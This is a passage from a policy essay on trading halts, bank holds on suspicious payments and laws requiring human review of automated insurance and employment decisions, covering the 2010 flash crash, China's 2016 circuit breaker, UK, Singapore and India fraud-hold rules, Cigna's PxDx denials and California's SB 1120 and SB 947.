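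High-frequency traders, whose software buys and resells very quickly, bought many of the first contracts. They soon began selling to reduce their holdings, and then traded contracts back and forth with each other. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Standing orders to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price fell 1.7 percent in 15 seconds. Because trading volume was still high, an algorithm that measured only volume could not detect the shortage of buyers.

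In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that fast traders' trading patterns when prices fell were the same as over the previous three days. These firms and the slower market makers had never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed 75,000 by trading as they normally did.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had a safeguard against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the exchange's software stopped completing trades if such a chain would have moved the E-mini more than six index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. After five seconds an auction set a single reopening price, as at the start of each day.

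The price steadied immediately and then rose. *The Flash Crash* by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), a different paper with the same short title, gives 2:55 as the time of full recovery, while the regulators reported that the E-mini was back near its earlier level by 3:08. The market-wide halt was not triggered because the rules at the time required a larger fall.

### Whether anybody deliberated

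Five seconds is enough time to press a cancel button or send an order already decided on, but hardly enough to find out why a market has fallen 5 percent. A pilot for the student-grades experiment described earlier suggested that people needed at least ten seconds just to predict whether someone would pass a class.

The auction offers a simpler explanation of the recovery. In normal trading, the exchange immediately matches each sell order with the best available buy order, and when few buy orders are left, the next one may be at a much lower price. During the pause, buy orders could accumulate, and the auction then matched them with the sell orders all at once. The CFTC and SEC found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew in those seconds. But the largest seller's algorithm, which had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, continued until about 2:51 and sold the other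 40,000 or so as prices rose.

The published research cannot show who sent the new orders. Kirilenko and colleagues could identify the accounts behind every completed trade, but nobody could complete a trade during the pause. Aldrich and colleagues had the order book to the millisecond, but the exchange does not publish the names behind the orders. Somebody would have to use the exchange's own records to separate the orders that people typed from those that software sent.

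It is not certain that the pause caused the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that as the crash began, reports of trades in a large S&P 500 index fund were arriving later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because the data looked wrong and returned once they could tell which prices were stale. The researchers call this idea preliminary and tenuous, and allow that the pause may have been necessary for the data problem to clear. It is hard to conclude much more from a single event.

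People did deliberate that afternoon, but during other pauses. Many trading firms had set their own systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that traders and risk managers could assess the situation. According to the CFTC and SEC, they asked whether the prices were errors, whether exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether their systems could handle the volume. Some feared a catastrophe that they had not yet heard about. These were sensible questions, and after considering them, a significant number of firms left the market altogether.

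As a result, there was a second collapse, in individual shares, while the E-mini was already recovering. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. Some firms switched to manual trading but could follow only a few securities, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. By about 3:00, after people had checked their data and systems, orders had returned and most prices were normal again.

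The pause that gave people time to think therefore made matters worse for several minutes before it made them better. A benefits clerk who refuses a doubtful recommendation stops one bad decision, but a trader who refuses to trade takes a buyer out of the market. When many traders do this at once, the price falls further, even though each refusal may be prudent on its own. The five-second pause seems to have worked because it didn't require anyone to make such a judgment. That makes it a poor precedent for the five-second minimum proposed for autonomous weapons, during which a person would have to assess a target.

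FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that members of the regulators' advisory committee similarly thought the five-second pause had worked well on May 6 but could be too short if major news moved the market.

### China's four days with a circuit breaker

China introduced market-wide halts on January 4, 2016. A rise or fall of 5 percent in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a rise or fall of 7 percent closed the market for the day.

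China's stock market circuit breaker closed the market on the rule's first day. After the 15-minute halt ended, the index fell to the 7 percent limit in seven minutes, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). On January 7, 2016, the market closed again after 14 minutes of trading, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016). That evening the securities regulator suspended the rule and admitted that it had amplified volatility, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute (BOFIT, 2016).

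The usual explanation is the "magnet effect", in which investors who expect a closure sell early to avoid it and so bring it about. The incentive takes only a little algebra. Let p be the chance that the market closes today. Suppose an investor expects to lose 5 percent by tomorrow if she is locked in, and to gain 2 percent from a rebound if the market stays open. Selling now is better when:

5p > 2(1 − p)

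This holds when p is above 2/7, or about 29 percent. If she has borrowed money and a closure would cost her 10 percent, she should sell once p passes 17 percent. Each sale pushes the index closer to the limit, which raises p and takes more investors past their own thresholds. The figures are invented, but the mechanism only requires that investors fear a closure and can see the limit approaching.

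The distance between the limits matters too. Once the Chinese index had fallen 5 percent, a further drop of 2.1 percent from that level would close the market for the day. In the United States, the index must fall a further 6.5 percent after the first halt to trigger the second, which lasts only 15 minutes. World Finance's *China scraps its circuit breaker mechanism* reported that critics called the Chinese thresholds too restrictive for this reason. A 15-minute halt just short of a day-long closure also gives traders time to consider that the market may soon close, and on January 4 this seems to have led many of them to sell.

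Investors had other reasons to sell that week. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) recounts that a ban on sales by shareholders with more than 5 percent of a company was about to expire, and that some analysts expected these shareholders to sell over a trillion yuan of shares. Even without a trading halt, a market that has fallen 5 percent is more likely than usual to reach 7 percent. Prices would probably have dropped without the rule, though perhaps not within seven minutes.

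### The halts of March 2020

American markets tested the same idea for longer in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The 7 percent rule halted trading on March 9, 12, 16 and 18. The S&P 500 finished the first three of those days down 7.6, 9.5 and 12.0 percent, so the halts did not stop the decline. On March 18 it finished down 5.2 percent. The index did not reach the next limit, 13 percent, on any of the four days, and there was no rush from one limit to the next like the one in China.

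In 2021 a working group set up by the exchanges concluded that the halts had worked as intended, had apparently calmed the market and had produced no significant magnet effect. The exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody knows how those days would have gone without it. Still, there was no rush to the second limit on four very bad days, which is decent evidence that the magnet effect depends on how a halt is designed.

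The halt on March 16 came almost as soon as the market opened. Investors had had a weekend to consider the news, and many wanted to sell on Monday morning. The fifteen-minute pause could have helped brokers handle the large number of orders, but it seems unlikely to have changed many minds about the pandemic.

### A delay too short for people

The American exchange IEX uses a pause too short for a person to think. It delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, partly by sending them through about 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable. The five-second pause in the E-mini was about 14,000 times as long.

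The delay addresses what Kirilenko and colleagues call "stale quote sniping". Suppose an investor's sell order on IEX is set to follow the market price, which has just risen from $10.00 to $10.01. A very fast trader who sees the change first could buy from the investor at $10.00 before the exchange updates the order. IEX delays the fast trader's order but not its own price updates, so the investor's price is already $10.01 when the trader's order arrives.

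IEX's deliberate delay removes an advantage that comes only from being slightly faster, and it protects people who never notice it. It doesn't improve decisions or correct errors. The SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016 over objections from competitors and trading firms, some of whom argued that the delay would complicate the market and make displayed prices less reliable. The SEC decided that such a small delay was compatible with its rules.

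### What halts cost

Trading halts most obviously harm people who need to sell. Trading on the Chinese exchanges normally lasts four hours a day, but on January 7, 2016, it lasted 14 minutes. Even if the closure was justified, someone who had to repay a broker that afternoon could not raise the money by selling shares.

A halt that is reasonable for one stock can also make other prices less accurate, because traders use the price of one security to judge another. On August 24, 2015, the American single-stock rules triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 securities. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like a single stock. Because some of the shares in those baskets were paused or had not yet opened for trading, traders could not easily work out what the funds were worth, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

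Trading can also move to markets that are still open. On May 6, 2010, the New York Stock Exchange was already using its own short volatility pauses for individual stocks, but other exchanges were free to keep trading those stocks. This is a good reason for the later American rules to cover all exchanges at once. A national regulator can't halt markets abroad, so an investor who can't sell at home may sell something else in another country to raise cash.

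### Halts when AI systems trade

In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund advised regulators to calibrate circuit breakers for rapid price moves driven by AI, and to review the rules on how much collateral traders must post. It worried that AI models might all respond to a shock in the same way, or might shut down when they encountered something new. If they shut down, people would suddenly have to handle an enormous number of trades themselves, much as the firms that fell back on manual trading did in 2010.

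These two failures need different pauses. If the models shut down, a five-second pause won't bring their orders back, and people may need several minutes to check their systems. If the models all sell because they have correctly interpreted the same bad news, a longer pause won't change the news, and a tight limit may just encourage them to sell sooner. An AI system that learns from past prices could presumably also learn to anticipate halts, which would strengthen any magnet effect, but this is speculation.

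The IMF also described a more hopeful possibility, that AI trading systems could handle a wider range of conditions than older algorithms and make flash crashes less likely. It judged that the current risks were contained. Exchange-traded funds run by AI, for example, held less than $1 billion in total.

Most of the firms that the IMF consulted considered a human in the loop essential to any AI-based strategy and were uncomfortable with AI creating and executing trades without oversight. They are unlikely to have meant that a person should approve each order, since fast traders were exchanging almost 2,000 contracts a second in the last seconds before the 2010 pause. A person can approve a strategy in advance, set limits on losses and switch the system off, but this is closer to a human on the loop. An exchange-wide halt is still necessary if a hundred firms reach their separate limits at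 the same time.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. The European Union had amended its securities markets directive in 2024 to provide for common standards on how trading venues set halts. Those standards apply whether a person or an AI system sends the order.

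### Why few people object

In the United States, stock exchanges usually propose the rules for trading halts, and the SEC approves them after public comment, using powers Congress gave it. Futures exchanges have their own safeguards, which the CFTC supervises. The chain of authority is fairly short, and anyone can look up the thresholds that trigger a halt beforehand.

Halts also apply to all investors equally. No official singles out an investor as suspicious, and someone who can't sell at 10:00 can usually sell at 10:15. Nor can a halt falsely reassure investors that somebody has considered their case, as a nominal approval can. China's experience shows that a badly designed pause does not stay acceptable for long, even when the regulator clearly has the authority to impose it. The regulator corrected its mistake within four days.

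Disputes are more likely where officials have to choose whom to protect. After the flash crash, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulatory body cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices 60 percent or more away from their 2:40 p.m. level. Many of these trades were made by small investors whose stop orders had sold their shares automatically. An investor who sold at 65 percent below the earlier price got the shares back, while one who sold at 55 percent below it bore the loss.

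## Holds on suspicious bank payments

A bank's hold stops one customer's payment, usually because software flagged it as suspicious, whereas a trading halt stops everyone. Banks want this power because transfers are now so fast that a thief can pass the money on while the victim is still on the phone. Britain's Faster Payments System, for example, moves money between accounts almost immediately.

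Thieves often trick bank customers into sending them money. For example, a caller claiming to work for the bank's fraud department persuades a customer to move her savings to a "safe" account. She logs in, passes every security check and sends the payment. British regulators call this authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Consumers lost £460 million to it in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the Payment Systems Regulator. In the year from October 2024, the victims' banks recovered only 16 percent of the value of reimbursable claims.

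### From risk score to release

Suppose a customer orders a £9,000 transfer to someone she has never paid. The bank's software compares the payment with her usual behaviour and with any information it has about the receiving account. One British bank told Frontier Economics that it runs 33 AI models for this and combines their results to choose payments for staff to review. If the risk looks high, the customer may first see a warning or questions. If the bank is still suspicious, it holds the money and someone from its fraud team calls her. After the call, the bank releases or refuses the payment.

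Bankers describe the purpose of the call as "breaking the spell". This can take several conversations, some of them hours long, and some customers never accept that they are dealing with a criminal. The conversation probably matters more than the wait. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reports that victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise what is happening. A delay of a few hours may save someone whom a fake bank official has rushed into paying, but a person who has trusted a fraudster for months will probably still trust him when the hold ends.

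Software also has trouble detecting small, one-off payments for goods that don't exist, because the payments look like ordinary shopping. One bank described prevention in these cases as "almost non-existent".

### Permission in Britain, duty in Singapore, proposal in India

British banks normally have until the end of the next business day to deliver a payment. HM Treasury's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* allow a bank until the end of the fourth business day if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer brought about the order by fraud or dishonesty. The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day, and may use the extra time only to contact the customer or another relevant party and decide whether to pay. HM Treasury describes the extension as up to 72 hours, but weekends don't count, so a bank can hold an order received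 on a Thursday until the following Wednesday.

Banks may delay payments under this rule but don't have to. The rule sets a maximum length for the pause, whereas a minimum decision window would set a minimum. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises banks' conduct, requires an "objective factual foundation" for the suspicion, according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA updates payments and e-money Approach Document*. A bank must pay as soon as its checks are complete and can't adopt a policy of waiting until day four, as Grant Thornton's *Final guidance on delayed payments to prevent APP fraud* explains. The regulations don't require a human to make the decision, so a bank could presumably let software send the questions and assess the answers.

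Singapore's rule is mandatory, although it comes from guidelines and an industry-wide initiative rather than a statutory instrument like the British one. The first version dealt with phishing, in which criminals obtain a customer's login details and make the payments themselves. When an account was emptying quickly, the bank had to block the transfer until the customer confirmed it, or notify the customer and hold the transfer for at least 24 hours (Chia, *Banks to have real-time fraud detection from mid-2025*, 2024). From October 15, 2025, seven major banks extended the safeguard to all digital transactions, including those customers authorise themselves (Association of Banks in Singapore, *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025*, 2025).

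The rule covers personal accounts with at least S$50,000 and applies once more than half the balance has left within 24 hours. If a customer with S$80,000 sends S$30,000 in the morning, the payment goes through. If she sends another S$15,000 that afternoon, the total reaches 56 percent of her balance, and the bank must hold or reject the second payment and any later ones. A thief who took only S$39,000 from her account would not trigger this rule, though the bank's other checks might catch him.

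In Singapore, a held payment goes out automatically after 24 hours unless the customer cancels it, so nobody at the bank has to review it. Banks there also impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours after certain risky steps, such as activating digital banking on a new device, and may limit or suspend payments during it. This description comes from the Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), a discussion paper that reviews foreign rules before making its own proposals.

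The Indian central bank proposed a one-hour delay on transfers of ₹10,000 (about $108) or more, during which the customer could cancel. Payments to merchants and recurring payments would be exempt. Transfers above that amount make up about 45 percent of reported fraud cases but 98.5 percent of the money lost. The threshold applies to each payment separately, so a fraudster could ask for eleven payments of ₹9,100 instead of one of ₹100,000. Frontier Economics found some evidence that fraudsters in Britain already encourage victims to split payments. Singapore's rule is harder to avoid this way because it applies to the total withdrawn in a day.

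| | United Kingdom | Singapore | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Permission, from October 30, 2024 | Duty, for all digital transactions from October 15, 2025 | Proposal, April 2026 |
| Trigger | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud | Over half of a balance of S$50,000 or more leaves within 24 hours | Transfer of ₹10,000 or more |
| Length | As long as checks need, up to the fourth business day | 24 hours, or immediate rejection | One hour |
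| If the customer does nothing | Bank decides | Held payment goes out | Payment normally goes out |

### What happened to fraud losses

By at least one measure, British losses to authorised push payment (APP) scams fell after October 2024. Frontier Economics estimates that APP scams over Faster Payments were about 21 percent lower by value than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent through the system.

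City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reported the opposite trend, citing UK Finance figures that show APP losses rising 19 percent in 2025 to £576.4 million, the highest since 2021. The two trends can both be right because the organisations count scams differently. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, and includes business and international payments. Frontier Economics counts it when the money left the account, and includes only scams that victims reported within six months. Many of the investment frauds that banks dealt with in 2025 would have begun before the new rules. But the six-month limit also makes the 21 percent figure weak evidence about slow scams, as UK Finance has objected.

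Some criminals may have switched to international payments, which the British reimbursement rules don't cover. Losses on those payments rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. On the pessimistic assumption that all of this increase was displaced fraud, the net saving would be £34 million a year, less than the £44 million to £56 million that banks spent annually on extra prevention, claims handling and compliance. Frontier Economics could not say how much of the increase the policy caused, and thinks domestic fraud would probably have grown without the policy.

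None of these figures measures the effect of holds. On October 7, 2024, 23 days before the delay law took effect, Britain began requiring banks to reimburse most APP victims, up to £85,000 a claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Both changes applied across the industry, so there was no comparable group of banks without them, and the evaluation did not cover the delay law. The banks with the worst fraud rates beforehand improved most, which Frontier Economics takes as a sign that reimbursement worked. It may have, but banks also tend to improve after an unusually bad year.

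Reimbursement also gave banks a reason to hold payments. Of 12 firms that had not joined an earlier voluntary reimbursement code, six reported new or changed payment delays, compared with two of the 11 that already reimbursed many of their customers. One of the firms outside the code had expected its losses to reach £15 million to £20 million a year. It began holding flagged payments for investigation, and its losses were about half the forecast. But the firm had made the forecast itself, and it also introduced new machine-learning models and clearer warnings.

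The £73 million may therefore not divide into one effect from reimbursement and another from holds. Reimbursement probably reduced fraud partly by making banks use holds, and permission to delay payments might have done little if customers had still borne the loss. To isolate the effect of holds, researchers would need to compare banks with the same liability, some using holds and others relying on warnings.

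There is less evidence from Singapore. Reported scam cases fell 26 percent and losses fell 12.6 percent in the first half of 2025, but the 24-hour hold on all digital transactions did not start until October.

### How many honest customers wait

The British evaluation could not establish what share of payments banks hold, or how many held payments are genuine, because banks did not supply comparable figures. One bank said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before", while another said it now stops fewer genuine payments than it did at first.

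Most of the payments that banks hold are probably genuine, because fraud is rare. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is a scam, and the software flags half of the scams and one in every 1,000 genuine payments. Out of a million payments, it flags 50 scams and about 1,000 genuine payments, so about 95 percent of the flagged payments are genuine. If the bank halved its false alarm rate, it would still hold about ten genuine payments for every scam it caught. These rates are invented, but software would have to flag very few genuine payments for most holds to catch scams.

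More alerts can still be worthwhile. One British bank increased its weekly alerts by 207 percent and reported that this contributed to a 193 percent increase in the value of fraud prevented. The value of fraud prevented per alert therefore fell only slightly, which suggests the bank had not yet run out of suspicious payments worth checking. The figures don't show how many more genuine customers the bank delayed.

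For many people a delay is only a nuisance, but it can hold up a house purchase or leave a company's staff without wages. One bank told Frontier Economics that it felt "stuck between a rock and a hard place" over payroll. Nobody seems to have counted these cases. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints against British banks, reported relatively few complaints about delays, though someone whose money arrived two days late may not bother to complain.

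### Whose decision is it?

The customer owns the money and has told the bank where to send it. A bank that refuses overrides an adult's choice, and may do so because of the customer's age. One British firm said it concentrates on customers who are "not very tech savvy", including older people with large balances.

Supporters of holds reply that a deceived customer hasn't really chosen what is about to happen. She meant to protect her savings, but the transfer would give them to a thief. A pause gives her time to discover the deception and makes her final decision more fully her own. The Association of Banks in Singapore describes its 24-hour pause as a "cognitive break".

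This reply works well for Singapore when the bank holds a payment rather than rejecting it, because the customer can then cancel it or let it go through. In Britain the bank makes the final decision, and it may still decide against customers who have answered all its questions. The reply also doesn't cover people whose payments were genuine. They give up some control so that the bank can protect somebody else, which may be fair when the only result is a day's delay but is harder to justify when a house sale is at risk.

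India's proposal would let customers exempt a particular payment or recipient from the hold, but the Reserve Bank of India acknowledges that a fraudster could talk a victim through doing so. Singapore doesn't allow customers to approve recipients in advance or, according to OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework*, to opt out. Customers who need a payment to go through sooner have to verify it with the bank, for instance by phone. Even transfers to a customer's own account at another bank may be delayed. Fintech News Singapore reported that when customers complained about this in letters to *The Straits Times*, the banks and the regulator replied that they could not check who owned an account at another bank, and that scammers had moved money through victims' own accounts.

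India's paper also proposes a measure much more intrusive than a one-hour delay. Customers aged 70 or over and people with disabilities would need a trusted person to approve transfers above ₹50,000, unless they opted out, which would take 24 hours. A trusted person, such as a relative, is less likely to be under the fraudster's influence. But that person could veto the use of money in which they have no legal interest, a difficulty that the central bank itself raises.

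### Limits, reasons and compensation

A British bank has a financial interest in stopping payments that might be scams. If there is a 2 percent chance that a £10,000 payment is a scam, the sending bank's half of the reimbursement gives it an expected loss of £100. If the bank stops a genuine payment, it may have to make a phone call and, if the customer has to borrow the £10,000 for four days at 8 percent, pay about £9 in interest. A bank that considered only its own costs would therefore stop many payments that were almost certainly genuine, which the legal requirement for reasonable grounds forbids.

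The time limit prevents a bank from freezing a payment indefinitely on suspicion. The bank must also tell the customer about the delay, why it happened and what she needs to do by the end of the next business day, unless telling her would be unlawful. She can then send the invoice or ask her solicitor to call while the payment can still arrive in time. Michigan's unemployment claimants had no such opportunity because their fraud questionnaires went to mailboxes that nobody monitored.

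Compensation is the weakest of the three protections. The British regulations make the bank liable for charges and interest that its customer has to pay because of the delay, even if the bank eventually refuses the payment. They do not mention a lost house purchase. The liability is to the bank's own customer. If a bank delays a payroll transfer, the employer can claim, but an employee who misses a rent payment as a result apparently cannot claim from the employer's bank under this provision.

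Parliament gave ministers the power to make these regulations, and customers can take complaints to the ombudsman, so the authority for holds is reasonably clear. But the public can't judge how banks use it. The Payment Systems Regulator publishes fraud and reimbursement rates for the largest banking groups. Without figures on delays to genuine payments, a bank can improve its position on these measures by making more honest customers wait, and the public can't see that it has done so.

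## American state laws requiring a person to deny insurance claims or dismiss workers

Many American states require a company doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. This is stricter than British payment rules, which let a bank refuse a transfer without a person making the decision. In March 2023 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

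### How Cigna's doctors signed

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", uses a list that pairs certain tests and treatments with the illnesses for which Cigna considers them necessary. A doctor sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. If the codes match, the software approves the claim. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors saw no patient records and signed the denials electronically in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty denials took about ten seconds.

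Denying 300,000 claims at an average of 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. Reading each file for six minutes would have taken 30,000 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would have taken her about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. The first refusal letter carried a doctor's signature, so a patient with less medical knowledge might reasonably have assumed that a doctor had considered the case.

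The old procedure had protected patients partly by being expensive. Staff entered a claim, a nurse screened it and a medical director reviewed it, which former executives said could cost a few hundred dollars per denial. Cigna therefore saved money by paying for cheap tests. PxDx made it profitable to deny them. In 2014 the company added a nerve test to the list after estimating that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 a claim. If each denial had cost even $200 to review, as under the old procedure, Cigna would have lost over $1 million a year by refusing these claims.

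Expensive review is a crude protection because it also makes insurers pay for useless tests. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that manual review would be an "administrative hassle", require many more medical directors and raise the cost of medicine. He said everyone benefits when insurers refuse to pay for unneeded care.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". According to the company's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, PxDx is simple sorting software without AI, used only after treatment and for about 50 low-cost procedures. Cigna automatically pays 94 percent of the claims that go through the system. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, and those in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for it. Cigna says that savings go to the employers and other clients who fund the plans, and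 that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

If the 94 percent figure held in those two months, the software paid about 4.7 million claims while the doctors refused 300,000. That is a considerable benefit, and the software may also have been right about most of the refusals, but its accuracy doesn't show what the doctors added. Cigna says the doctors review claims whose codes don't match, but it didn't answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers. An average of 1.2 seconds is too short to read a patient's history, so on these figures the doctors approved the refusals in name only.

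### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023 over its use of software to deny claims. Cigna's health plans require a medical director to decide what is medically necessary, and the company argued that it had complied because its medical directors used the software. *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (Courthouse News, 2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd rejected this reading of the plans in March 2025, writing that it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

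The ruling is encouraging for people who think a signature should reflect a real review, but it is narrow. It depends on the wording of Cigna's plans, and at that stage a judge decides only whether the patients' allegations amount to a plausible claim. Drozd also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, along with three plaintiffs whose bills had not gone through PxDx. In its formal answer about a month later, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

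By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked the court to give the patients until October 29, 2026, to seek permission to sue on behalf of others. The case shares witnesses with a similar one in Connecticut. The California court has not yet decided whether Cigna broke the law.

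### What California now requires of insurers

California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so. This person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. The rule covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its software isn't AI.

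A doctor who signed a batch of denials without opening the files would clearly break SB 1120. The law sets no minimum review time, so it is less clear whether a doctor who opens each file for five seconds breaks it, and a regulator would probably need the insurer's computer logs to discover the problem. One modest check is that a denial must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for it. A reviewer who can't explain the decision on the phone probably hasn't read much of the file.

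The time limits in SB 1120 are all maximums. An insurer has five business days to decide on a proposed treatment once it has the information it needs, or 72 hours if waiting would seriously threaten the patient's health. It has 30 days to decide on treatment the patient has already had. The regulator can impose a penalty for each missed deadline or other failure.

Other states have set different limits. A 2025 Arizona law requires the medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment, apparently to prevent directors from signing denials in batches. Texas in the same year prohibited automated systems from making adverse decisions even in part, while Nebraska prohibited only those based solely on AI. None of these laws covers everyone with health insurance. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to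 process claims, and federal law generally shields these plans from state insurance rules.

The federal government is testing a similar requirement in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The WISeR model, announced in June 2025, is a six-year trial in six states, beginning in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help screen requests for certain services, but only a licensed clinician may decide that a request fails Medicare's rules. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for quality measures. The clinician therefore works for a firm that gains from refusals, which is a reason to examine closely how often refusals are reversed and not rely on the clinician's presence.

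### What appeals reveal

Health insurers denied about a quarter of claims in California in 2024, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). That figure covers denials for any reason, so it doesn't measure how often software or doctors wrongly judged care unnecessary. Appeals are only slightly more informative because so few people file them. PBS News Hour cites federal data showing that insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and customers appealed about 0.2 percent of them. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

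Patients who do appeal may often win. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of the House committee responsible for health policy, wrote to Cigna after the PxDx report. According to ProPublica, she cited a reversal rate of about 80 percent for a group of the company's prior-authorisation denials (refusals to approve treatment in advance). She suggested that if Cigna's commercial plans had similar rates, PxDx was making patients pay for care their insurance should cover. The comparison is uncertain because prior authorisation concerns different treatments, and people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal.

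If 5 percent of the 300,000 patients appealed and 80 percent of them won, Cigna would have reversed 12,000 denials, and nobody would have checked the 285,000 that were not appealed. If only one in ten of those was wrong, 28,500 wrong denials would have stood, more than twice as many as were corrected on appeal. A regulator could better estimate the error rate by having outside doctors review a random sample of denials, because the sample would include patients who did not appeal.

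### Time for the doctor and time for the patient

Van Terheyden waited seven months for payment for a test he had already had. But a patient who needs approval before a scan or an operation has to wait for the care itself, and may get worse. This is why SB 1120 forbids software to delay care as well as to deny it. For the same reason, a compulsory 72-hour wait before every decision would be a bad reform, even if reviewers used the time well.

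A minimum reading time would be much less dangerous. If a doctor had to spend at least two minutes on a file before refusing a request, the patient would wait two minutes longer for a refusal, and approvals would not be delayed. The danger is that requests would pile up. Two minutes for each of Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 10,000 hours instead of 100, and an insurer that did not hire more doctors would soon have sick people waiting. SB 1120 provides for notices and possible penalties when an insurer misses a deadline, but the section that sets the deadlines doesn't treat an overdue request as approved.

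Two minutes would not guarantee any thought either. A doctor could leave the file open and read something else, and the experiments described earlier suggest that people who see a machine's answer first may gain little from extra time. The California Medical Association's *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere with* (2024) presents the physicians' case for SB 1120, that AI is a useful tool but should not have the final say. That case is persuasive only if doctors exercise their own judgment, and PxDx shows that they can exercise very little even when the law requires their involvement.

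### The bill that California's governor vetoed

Employers also use software to judge workers. In an OECD survey, 90 percent of American managers said they had at least one tool for automated management, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). Such tools may score productivity, track attendance or summarise customer ratings, and employers can use the results to discipline or dismiss workers.

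In September 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, the first "No Robo Bosses Act". According to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*, the bill would have required a person to review any disciplinary or dismissal decision made primarily by software, and allowed workers to request the previous 12 months of data used to judge them. Employers would also have had to give 30 days' notice before starting to use automated systems for decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. Because the notice would have covered the system and not each dismissal, even this broad bill would not have given workers time to object before losing their jobs.

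A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that SB 7 treated independent contractors like employees and would make them more expensive for small businesses. The chamber also campaigned against AI rules that it said could make California less competitive. In his *Veto Request* (2025), state senator Steven Choi complained that the bill covered low-risk tools and decisions in which people already took part. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state's federation of labor unions, replied that without such a law workers would become "collateral damage" of new technology.

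Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13, 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he agreed unregulated systems could harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for even innocuous tools. He also wanted to see first how well the state's forthcoming privacy regulations worked. Most of his objections concerned notice and the bill's breadth, and the next bill kept a narrower requirement for human review.

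### What a manager must do from July 2027

Newsom signed that bill, SB 947, on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. It bars employers from using software to break labor or civil rights laws, to infer a worker's protected status, or to predict and punish the exercise of legal rights. Its rules on human review and notice cover only discipline and dismissal. Under the full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may never rely "solely" on an automated system for these decisions. An employer who relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the decision, and can't use the software's output if that person fails to corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

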